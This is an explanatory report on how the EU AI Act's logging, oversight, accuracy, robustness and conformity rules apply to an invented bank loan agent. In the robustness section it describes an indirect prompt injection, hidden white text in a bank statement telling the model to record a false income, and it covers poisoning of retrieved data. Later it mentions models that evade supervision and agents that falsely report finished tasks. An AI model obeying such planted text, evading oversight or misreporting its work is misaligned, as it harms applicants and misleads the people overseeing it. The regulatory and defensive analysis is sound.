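The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, the bank can refer to its GDPR data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same material.

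This assessment can be useful evidence later because it records how the bank said its oversight would work. If the bank wrote that an officer would examine every refusal, but the logs show one officer clearing 300 refusals in an hour, an authority would have good reason to doubt that the oversight was real.

Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation. For most Annex III systems, it applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Telling applicants only that a system scored their application would at best explain the system's role.

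The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and for loans it often does. In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated credit assessment, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a similar right. Article 86 may therefore matter more to a job applicant whose rejection involved a human decision than to someone whom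 the loan agent refused on its own.

### Reconstructing one refused loan

Suppose the bank bought the loan agent from a software company, and the agent refused a €10,000 loan to a self-employed translator who earns about €4,200 a month. An investigator would need the following records.

| Question | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which system handled the case? | Log of the versions of all four smaller agents, the language model and its instructions | Provider or bank |
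| What information did it have? | Copies of the bank statements and credit report as the agent retrieved them | Bank |
| What did each agent do? | Log of each request to another program, each reply, the income table and the score | Provider or bank |
| Why did that score lead to a refusal? | The threshold in the settings, and the design choices in the technical documentation | Bank and provider |
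| Had the provider tested such cases? | Signed test reports, and the limits stated in the instructions for use | Provider |
| What did a person do? | Log of what the officer saw, how long the case was open and what the officer decided | Bank |
| What did the applicant learn? | The refusal letter and any later explanation | Bank |

In this invented case, the statement gave the translator's income as "4.200,00", the format used in much of continental Europe. The agent that makes the tables read this as 4.20. The agent that scores applicants then worked correctly, giving the translator the very low score that an income of 4.20 would warrant.

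If the log contained only the final income figure and the score, the refusal would look sound. The investigator finds the mistake by comparing the original statement with the table. The signed test reports show that the provider tested the system only with statements in the British format. The officer's log shows that the case was open for nine seconds and that the screen displayed the score without the statement. The provider's testing and the oversight it designed were therefore both inadequate, and the bank has to explain why the case was open for only nine seconds.

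The Act expressly requires the test reports, but any requirement to keep copies of the retrieved statements or a record of each intermediate step follows only from the general standard of traceability in Article 12. A bank that wants these copies and records should specify them when it buys the agent.

The bank should also base its explanation to the translator on these records. If it asked the language model why the agent had refused the loan, the model might give a plausible reason, such as unstable self-employment, that had not affected the decision.

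### Why agents are harder to trace

An investigator who re-enters an old application into a conventional scoring program should get the same score. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same input, and its supplier may have replaced or withdrawn the version that handled the case. Rerunning the case may therefore not reproduce what the agent originally did.

The data change too. If a credit agency corrects the translator's record a week after the refusal, a log that contains only a link to the record will lead the investigator to the corrected version. A digital fingerprint of the original would prove that the record had changed, but the investigator would need a copy to see what the agent had read.

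An agent may also choose which tools to use and in what order, so it can take different steps for two similar applicants. If the company that runs a tool updates it without notice, the loan agent's behaviour can change even though the agent's provider has changed nothing. The log therefore needs to include each request to a tool and the reply, as well as the tool's version if the provider can find it out.

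*prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international logging standard sampled on an iTeh Standards sales page, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. What matters can also change later, even through interactions with other AI systems. The draft leaves open whether AI systems can adapt their own logging or whether people have to reconfigure it. It also notes that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

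A complete technical log might still miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough when people and AI share the work. Many serious failures arise from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. For example, the log may record that the officer confirmed the translator's refusal, but not that the officer believed a colleague had already checked the income.

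This is a rather broad interpretation of Article 12, because the article requires the *system* to record events, and much of what goes wrong between colleagues happens outside the system. But a bank that wants to know whether its oversight works would benefit from recording who was supposed to check what.

### Who assesses compliance

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. Under Article 43(2), providers of all Annex III systems except biometric ones can do this themselves, without a notified body. The loan agent is in this group.

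Under Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that the development process and monitoring after release match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking that indicates compliance, and registers the system in the EU database.

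An obvious objection is that providers assess their own documentation. If a provider wrongly believes that a nine-second review is effective oversight, no outside assessor will challenge that belief at this stage. Recital 125 gives a partly practical reason for this arrangement. Outside certifiers had experience with product safety but less with other risks of AI, so the Act limits their role "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems.

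The provider of a biometric system may assess its own compliance only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission adopts. Otherwise a notified body must examine the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. The notified body can inspect the training and test data, demand or run further tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. Until harmonised standards cover more than quality management, or the Commission adopts common specifications, these providers will probably need a notified body.

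AI systems in products follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may involve a notified body. The Omnibus applies the same procedure to systems that fall under both product law and Annex III. If a product law lets manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, they may do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

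### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the original text, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

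| Change to the loan agent | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider corrects the layout of the refusal letter | No new assessment |
| The provider switches to a new model that passes the tests it set out in the initial assessment | Probably no new assessment |
| The provider makes an unplanned switch to a model that refuses noticeably more people | Probably a new assessment |
| The provider adds applicants' online purchases as a source of data | Probably a new assessment, unless it had planned this |
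| The provider offers the agent for ranking job applicants | A new assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |

Providers of agents therefore have a strong incentive to plan changes in advance. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes, their effect on performance and the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. A statement such as "we will update the model regularly" would almost certainly be too vague. However, a provider cannot describe the performance of a model that does not exist yet. It could instead specify the tests that any replacement must pass and the results it must achieve, though no authority appears to have confirmed that this is enough.

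It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. Read literally, the word includes changes that improve compliance. It makes more sense to ask whether the change casts doubt on the earlier assessment. Replacing the model usually does, because the old test reports describe a different model, and the provider will not know whether the results still hold until it repeats the tests.

If the loan agent needs a new assessment, the provider examines its own system again, so the added work is mainly testing and paperwork. The consequences are greater for a biometric system certified by a notified body, because that body must assess any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

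### Inspections and fines

Most outside scrutiny of the loan agent comes after release. Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for a bank's use of AI in its financial services. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the relevant authority.

Article 74(12) entitles the authority to full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, where relevant and as far as necessary. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests and checks based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. In the translator's case, the authority would probably not need the code, because it can already find the error in the statement, the table and the test reports.

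The source code of an agent built on a language model shows which tools the agent can use, but it may not reveal much about how the agent behaves, because much of that behaviour comes from the model. Good logs and the ability to run tests are likely to be more useful.

If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. Under Article 82, the authority can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk. The bank may therefore have to stop using the agent even if the file is complete.

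National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the same documentation if they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. For most breaches by providers and deployers, including missing documentation, missing logs and inadequate oversight, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €5 million could face at most €150,000. Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate limit of €7.5 million or 1%. The highest fines, up to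 €35 million or 7%, are for prohibited practices.

The list of breaches in Article 99(4) omits Articles 27 and 86. If the bank skipped its impact assessment or refused to explain a decision, the penalty would depend on national law and could vary by country. For the systems it supervises, however, the AI Office can fine companies under the Omnibus for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

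### The standards on quality management and logging

A provider that follows harmonised standards benefits from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its answers on standardisation that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that the provider does not comply.

The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

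An annex to each harmonised standard shows which parts of the law it covers. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the annex listed:

- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation before release and keeping it up to date;
- the opening sentence of Article 17(1) and all its points from (a) to (m), with point (g) covered only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9;
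- Article 72, on monitoring after release.

The annex expressly excluded Article 17(2), which adjusts the quality management duties to company size. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the final version, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, mentions only Article 17 by number. A provider should therefore check the annex to the published 2026 version before relying on the standard for Article 11 or Article 72.

There is some doubt about whether the presumption under Article 40 can extend to Article 17. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. But the Omnibus added a passage to Article 40 that also refers to a presumption for the obligations in Section 3, which include Article 17. Since the Commission has now cited a standard written mainly for Article 17, authorities will probably accept the wider reading.

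Neither the draft annex nor the announcement extends EN 18286 to Articles 12 to 15. A software company that follows the standard can expect authorities to presume that its procedures are in order, but not that the loan agent keeps adequate logs, gives accurate results or allows effective oversight. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption at all. The European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new one.

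Two drafts cover logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, dates from May 2026 and is the first part of a series that includes the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Its table of contents follows the purposes in Article 12, with separate headings for events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for monitoring after release, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. Another heading covers continual reassessment of what to log, which suits agents whose tools and models keep changing.

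That draft refers to the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for some of its requirements. The international draft groups the triggers for a log entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For the loan agent, the triggers might be a refusal, a warning that applicants' incomes no longer resemble those in the test data, and an officer's decision to override the agent. iTeh Standards lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date, less than six months before the duties begin for the loan agent.

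On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the drafting of EU standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The committee that drafts the standards includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, and the standards can determine whether a company or an authority has to prove its case.

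## Accuracy, robustness and testing

Articles 9 and 15 address the quality of a system's decisions. Logging does not ensure that quality, since a bank can keep perfect logs of a loan agent that makes bad decisions. Under Article 15(1), a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

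### No fixed pass mark

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, points out that the Act also does not clearly define any of those three terms. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (European Commission, *Article 15*), but someone still has to decide what benchmark score is good enough.

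Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asked the standards bodies to write standards for the Act, takes "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. The loan agent therefore need not match the best result in a recent paper, but its provider would struggle to defend it if it made more mistakes than the scoring software banks already use.

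A single accuracy threshold for all systems would make little sense, because the same error rate can be harmless in one use and disastrous in another. But without one, the provider of the loan agent, which assesses its own system, also chooses the threshold it must meet. In *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, whether a provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits is a yes-or-no question. Deciding whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use requires a contextual assessment. An authority can therefore see immediately that a figure is missing, but may have to argue at length that a figure is too low.

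### What counts as an error

Suppose the provider tests the loan agent on 1,000 applications and knows which applicants would repay.

| | Agent approves | Agent refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Would default | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The agent decides 950 of the 1,000 cases correctly, so its statistical accuracy is 95%. A program that approved everybody would already score 90%. AESIA's *Accuracy guideline* (2025) recommends comparing a system with trivial baselines like this one, among others. For language models, it also lists BERT and the first three GPT models, which are now so old that beating them would prove very little.

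If a "positive" result means that the agent predicts default, the 20 wrongful refusals are false positives and the 30 bad loans are false negatives. Some lenders use the terms the other way round, so the instructions for use should define "positive". The 95% figure does not show that the agent wrongly refuses 2.2% of the people who would repay (20 of 900) and misses 30% of those who would default (30 of 100).

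The provider can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. With a stricter cut-off, a lender would make fewer bad loans but refuse more people who would have repaid. Choosing the cut-off that earns the lender the most money would not be enough under Article 9, which concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. AESIA also wants providers to choose metrics that fit the system's purpose and help to reduce the risks they have identified.

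If the agent gives each applicant a probability of default, the provider should also check whether defaults occur as often as predicted (calibration). Of 200 applicants given a 10% probability, about 20 should default. If 40 do, the risk is twice what a bank relying on the score would expect.

But good calibration is not enough. An agent that gave each of the 1,000 applicants a 10% probability would be well calibrated overall but could not tell good borrowers from bad ones. In one of its examples, AESIA measures this ability by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. This measure depends only on how the system ranks people, so a badly calibrated system can still score well.

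AESIA also advises that each output should ideally include a measure of its uncertainty. A language model may well output "90%" when prompted for a confidence level, but the provider should compare such figures with actual outcomes before a credit officer relies on them.

### Results for different groups

Suppose 90 of the 900 applicants who would repay are self-employed, and the agent wrongly refuses 9 of them and 11 of the other 810. The rate of wrongful refusal is then 10% for the self-employed and 1.4% for everyone else. The overall rate of 2.2% hides this difference because the self-employed are a small part of the sample.

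The average can also mislead a bank whose customers differ from the people in the test. If 40% of the bank's creditworthy applicants were self-employed, the same agent would wrongly refuse about 4.8% of all creditworthy applicants, more than twice the declared figure.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the degree of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but does not specify how finely to divide them. An agent might treat women and the self-employed fairly on average but still refuse self-employed women far too often. Checking every combination would soon leave too few people in each group to measure accuracy reliably, so the provider has to choose the groups where it expects harm.

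In another of AESIA's examples, a system that detects false complaints to the police, the provider collects the same share of complaints from each territory so that populous areas do not dominate. This is a good way to compare territories, but to measure the system's accuracy in real use, the provider would have to weight each territory's results by the number of complaints it produces instead of taking a simple average.

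### Why repayment is an incomplete test

Filling in the table requires knowing whether the refused applicants would have repaid. In practice the bank never finds out, because it did not lend to them. Once the agent is in use, the bank sees only what happens to the 910 people the agent approved, of whom 880 (96.7%) repay.

Suppose the agent became much stricter and wrongly refused another 200 people who would have repaid. Wrongful refusals would rise from 20 to 220, nearly a quarter of all creditworthy applicants. The bank would see 680 of 710 borrowers repay, or 95.8%, which is less than one percentage point lower than before. The bank can detect bad loans from repayment data, but it can learn almost nothing from that data about wrongful refusals, which are the main risk to applicants' rights.

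The provider has several partial remedies. Credit officers can reassess a sample of refused applications, though this measures only whether the agent's decisions match theirs, and they may make the same mistakes. The provider can also look at how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but those who found a loan elsewhere may be better risks than those who did not, and their loans may have had different terms. The most direct evidence would come from lending to a random sample of applicants the agent would have refused. That would leave some of them with debts they could not pay, and it may conflict with consumer credit law. A bank might limit such an experiment to small loans for applicants just below the cut-off, but it would learn little about the rest.

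Testing on the bank's old records does not solve the problem, because those records lack outcomes for people its officers refused. A provider that declares a rate of wrongful refusal should therefore explain how it decided which refusals were wrong.

### How much a test can prove

Even when its answer key is correct, a test covers only a sample of cases. If the agent gets 950 of 1,000 right, its true accuracy on similar applications may be somewhat higher or lower. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result. Wilson's method, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives an interval from about 93.5% to 96.2%.

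The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. The agent wrongly refused 9 of 90 self-employed applicants, and the same method gives an interval from about 5% to 18%. A provider that wants a reliable figure for a small group has to test more members of that group than a random sample would include.

An agent that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still have an error rate of just under 1%. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the provider can rule out a rate of 1% but not one slightly lower. For a bank that decides 100,000 applications a year, that could mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions. To rule out error rates above 0.1% at the same confidence, the provider would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

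These calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the agent will meet in use. Testing on another 10,000 bank statements in the British number format would have narrowed the interval without revealing the mistake that lost the translator a loan.

The test cases must also be new to the system. AESIA warns that using test data to adjust a system tends to inflate the measured accuracy. In its police example, the provider gives each complaint a digital fingerprint to make sure no text appears in both the training and test data. This catches only exact copies, because changing one comma changes the fingerprint. If a person applied for two loans a month apart, the applications would count as different cases even though they contained nearly the same information.

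Chance also affects comparisons between models. Suppose the provider replaces the agent's language model and the number of correct decisions rises from 950 to 957. The new model corrects 20 of the old errors but makes 13 new ones. McNemar's test, one of several that AESIA suggests, uses only these 33 cases, and a split of 20 to 13 could easily arise by chance. The provider could not reasonably advertise the new model as more accurate, and would benefit from examining each of the 13 new errors.

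### Thresholds set in advance

Providers must test high-risk systems before release and, as appropriate, during development. *Article 9* requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider that chose its metric after seeing the results could report that its agent was 95% accurate and omit that it missed 30% of defaulters.

The article does not explain what makes a threshold probabilistic. It could mean a maximum error rate, such as "the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 3% of creditworthy applicants", or a maximum rate with a level of confidence, such as "we are 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%". The loan agent's result of 20 in 900 meets the first threshold but not the second, because the true rate could plausibly be a little above 3%. The second is safer for applicants because a provider cannot meet it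 by getting lucky on a small test. A provider that uses the first should at least report the confidence interval next to the result.

Under Article 9(6), testing must also ensure that the system complies with the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 14. A provider that never tested whether officers could correct the agent's decisions would therefore arguably not have completed its testing. Article 60 permits tests in real-world conditions, but they are not compulsory.

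The results belong in the signed test reports that Annex IV requires. The instructions for use should give the bank more than "95% accurate". A useful statement would include the rates of wrongful refusals and bad loans, the figures for important groups with their uncertainty, where and when the test applications came from, and the cut-off the provider used.

### Long chains of actions

The provider might test each of the loan agent's four smaller agents separately, but the whole system can be less accurate than any of them. If each is right 99% of the time, any mistake spoils the final decision, and the mistakes are independent, the system is right about 96% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). Under the same assumptions, an agent that takes 20 steps is right about 82% of the time.

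Multiplying the steps' accuracy rates does not give a reliable answer either. The agent could be 99% accurate overall if the mistakes in the 20 steps all fell on the same difficult applications, but only 80% accurate if they all fell on different ones. Some mistakes do no harm, such as reading an income of €4,200 as €4,190, and a later step may correct others. But a step that works well on correct input may fail on faulty input from an earlier step. An agent that plans its own work may also take more steps in difficult cases, where mistakes are more likely.

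The provider therefore has to test the complete task, from the original documents to the decision. This is consistent with Article 9 of the Act, which requires testing of the high-risk *system*, and with the European Commission's standardisation request, which defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. Tests of single steps still help to find where an error arose.

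### Errors, backups and feedback loops

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. For the loan agent, such problems include a blurred photograph of a payslip, a bank statement in an unexpected format and a credit agency whose server does not respond. An agent that treated a missing credit record as proof that the applicant had no debts would not be resilient.

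The provider could test this by taking applications that the agent handles correctly and changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents. It should also submit some applications several times unchanged, because an agent built on a language model may approve a person on one run and refuse the same person on the next. An agent with an average accuracy of 95% could still produce many such cases.

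The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness but does not require it. A backup for the loan agent might be a second credit agency, and a fail-safe plan might send the case to an officer if neither agency responds. Redundancy helps only if the backup does not fail for the same reason as the original. Running the same table-making program twice would have produced the same wrong income for the translator, and several automated checkers can also share a weakness.

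Systems that continue to learn after release must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The loan agent could easily create such a feedback loop. If it wrongly refuses most self-employed applicants, it will have few repayment records from them to learn from, and so little evidence that could correct the mistake. If it also treats its past refusals as examples of bad borrowers, the mistake may grow.

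It is not clear which agents "continue to learn". A system that adjusts its own model every night plainly does. An agent with a fixed model that looks up its earlier decisions and follows them as precedents probably should count too, because the same loop can arise. The case for counting a system is weaker if the provider trains a new version once a year and tests it before release. Even then, the provider would need to deal with the bias to show that the new version is accurate enough.

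### Attacks on the system

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The loan agent is especially exposed because it reads documents that applicants supply. Applicants have no authority to give the agent instructions, but one could hide a sentence in a bank statement, in white text on a white background, telling the language model to record an income of €6,000. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, calls this an "indirect prompt injection". The Act does not use the term, but its reference to inputs designed to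 cause mistakes seems wide enough to cover it.

The draft interprets data poisoning more broadly than Article 15(5), which refers to the training data set, by including the poisoning of data that a system retrieves while in use. This broader interpretation suits agents because someone could influence an agent's decisions by altering a website or database it consults, without changing the training data.

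CEN and CENELEC accept in the draft that no one can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not cover conventional computer security, so a provider that follows the whole draft could still lose applicants' records through a stolen password. The provider would need other standards to address that risk.

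### What the Commission requested and what exists

In its June 2025 request, the European Commission asked for standards that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics and levels. It warned against confusing accuracy with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. Where justified, the standards should also set out metrics for particular kinds of system, to be measured against "suitably defined levels". The drafters could therefore specify figures for credit scoring, but they do not have to. On robustness, the Commission required only that the standards cover everything in Article 15(4).

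A later standard might therefore still leave the number to the provider, as the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, does for risk. According to CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The draft also has a chapter on testing, with separate headings for test plans, real-world conditions and test reports.

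One draft, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness. DIN registered it as a project in May 2025. The drafters have since split it, and on 4 August 2026 DIN opened separate projects for prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness. DIN's entries give no stage for either project and list no draft for sale. The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a draft on transparency, although DIN still lists it under the title "Accuracy and robustness". AESIA's guide, which predates the split, also refers readers to the old number.

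The other two drafts, prEN 18228 and prEN 18282, are further along. In May 2026, both reached the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment on a draft. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome of either enquiry by early December. A sales listing from iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026. The accuracy and robustness standards will almost certainly miss that target. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to renew it, as it did in 2025. After publication, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. The quality management standard took legal effect about three months after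 it was adopted.

If prEN 18228 appears on time and the review takes as long, the provider of the loan agent could rely on the standard from about July 2027, five months before the provider's duties begin. The provider may have to design and test the agent without any finished standard on accuracy or robustness. In that case it should record why it chose its metrics and thresholds, because an authority that later disagrees will have no official figure to compare them with.

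## The case that the existing duties fit autonomous systems

The provider of the loan agent may have to build it before most of the standards exist, but the Act already sets out what the agent must achieve. On one view, those duties suit autonomous systems as they stand, and the remaining work is engineering. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues this in detail, although it concedes serious gaps.

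### Why agents might need no law of their own

The Act attaches most of its duties to a system's use rather than its design. An applicant wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether a conventional scoring model or an agent made the mistake. Nannini and colleagues point out that most agents share one design, a language model that calls on other software. Such an agent is high-risk if it ranks job applicants but not if it summarises meeting notes. A law based on design would treat both uses alike, and legislators would have to revise it whenever developers changed their methods. The Commission's preliminary answer on agents uses the same reasoning.

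The Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy. Nannini and colleagues read it as covering both an agent that asks permission before every action and one that never does. The law firm Bristows says that a chatbot may meet only some elements of the definition, whereas an agent meets all of them. On this reading, agents are the clearest example of what the legislators set out to regulate.

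Article 14(3) ties oversight to autonomy, so the duty becomes stricter as agents become more independent, without any amendment to the law. If no measure gives people adequate oversight of a particular agent, its provider is not allowed to sell it for a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues accept this consequence and write that in such cases the framework "is operating as designed".

This view can therefore be right even if some agents cannot comply. To refute it, a critic would have to show that hardly any useful agent can comply, or that agents can comply formally while people lack real control. Critics mostly make the second argument, saying that people cannot follow or reverse an agent's actions in time.

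### An inventory of what the agent does

Nannini and colleagues set out twelve steps to compliance. The task they call foundational is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. The loan agent's inventory might begin like this.

| Action | Data and connected systems | People affected |
|---|---|---|
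| Fetch records | Bank statements, credit report; the applicant's bank, a credit agency | Applicant, joint account holders, people named in payments |
| Make the income table | Bank statements; the language model's supplier | The same people |
| Score the applicant | Income table, credit report | Applicant, any co-borrower |
| Send the decision | Contact details; the email system | Applicant, any co-borrower |
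| Pay out the loan | Account number; the bank's payment system | Applicant, anyone who guarantees the loan |

For each tool, the provider asks whether the tool processes personal data, works with a connected device, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Each "yes" points to another law. The loan agent's provider would find that the GDPR applies to almost every tool, and that DORA, the EU regulation on the resilience of financial firms' IT systems, probably applies too. It would also notice that the agent reads information about people who never applied for a loan, such as an applicant's landlord.

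*AI Agents Under EU Law* places the inventory near the end of the sequence, after classification and design, although it is supposed to be the foundation. Smith's blog summary of the same title gives a more sensible order: "Inventory first, classify second."

A provider cannot use the inventory to determine whether a system is high-risk, because that depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. The news agent stays outside Annex III no matter how many readers its inventory lists. The method helps a provider find existing duties, but it does not help people affected by a system that the Act leaves largely unregulated.

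The provider next has to draw what Nannini and colleagues call the automation boundary, which separates the actions an agent may take alone from those a person must confirm. They want the deployer to be able to adjust this boundary. They think reviewing an action afterwards is not enough if nobody can undo it and the remaining risk is unacceptable. They also want holds on actions enforced outside the language model, partly because a model may have learned to evade supervision during training.

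The boundary should depend on the individual case as well as the type of action. One of their examples is a credit score close to the cut-off, where a wrong outcome is more likely. If the loan agent's cut-off were 0.60, an applicant who scored 0.58 would go to an officer, while one who scored 0.15 might not.

This rule would have failed the translator whose income the agent misread as 4.20. The mistake produced a score far below the cut-off, so the case would have looked easy. A score near the cut-off indicates doubt about the decision only if the data are right. The bank would also need triggers based on the data, or it could hold every refusal.

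Nannini and colleagues propose that when an action is held for review, the system should suspend only the steps that depend on it. While an officer considers a refusal, the loan agent could finish checking the applicant's identity but not send the letter. Once the officer decides, the system would recheck the suspended steps against current information. This reduces the delay that might otherwise tempt a bank to cut back on oversight.

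### The gaps they concede

Nannini and colleagues admit that nobody can test every route an agent might take. An agent that can choose among *k* tools at each of *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences, or 9,765,625 with five tools and ten steps. The Act does not demand exhaustive testing, so a provider can still comply, but it needs a good argument that the routes it tests are representative.

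Some agents also find new tools while they work. The Act calls for written agreements between the provider and its suppliers, but the provider cannot have an agreement with a supplier that nobody knew about when it assessed the system and that the agent picked later. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues judged that no current software framework for building agents, such as LangChain, produced an adequate audit trail under the record-keeping rules in Article 12. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A log therefore has to record what happened in the connected systems, not just the agent's account of it.

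The most serious problem that Nannini and colleagues concede is that an agent's behaviour can change gradually without any update, for example as it accumulates memories of earlier cases. The Act's rules on substantial modification are written for changes that someone can identify. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and comparing its behaviour with the results of the original assessment. They conclude that a provider that cannot trace such drift in a high-risk agent cannot lawfully put it on the EU market. They describe this as the law today, but the duties that apply to the loan agent begin only in December 2027.

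They know of no validated way to judge whether oversight remains proportionate along a chain of agents when no person sees the intermediate results. They also leave open whether Article 14 permits supervision after the fact or through audits. If it does not, they suggest amending it through delegated acts under Article 97. That looks doubtful, because Article 97 lets the Commission change only listed provisions, and Article 14 is not among them. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act themselves.

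A provider can avoid several of these problems by giving the loan agent a fixed list of tools, an unchanging model and no memory of earlier applicants. The argument that the Act fits autonomous systems is strongest for agents restricted in this way, but the restrictions also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) begins with a dilemma. If a person approves every action, there is little point in using an agent, but if the person only reviews overall patterns, harm may occur before the review. In the paper's main example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines some meetings. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week most of the declined meetings are with students who need supervision, which the research leader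 would never have wanted.

Their answer is for the person in charge to write down, before the agent starts, what they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the loan agent:

- purposes: decide applications for consumer loans according to the applicant's ability to repay;
- authorisation boundaries: use only the bank statements and the credit report, and never send a refusal without an officer's release;
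- considerations: an irregular income is not in itself a sign of unreliability;
- escalation triggers: call an officer if the records conflict, or if refusals of self-employed people rise by a quarter in a week.

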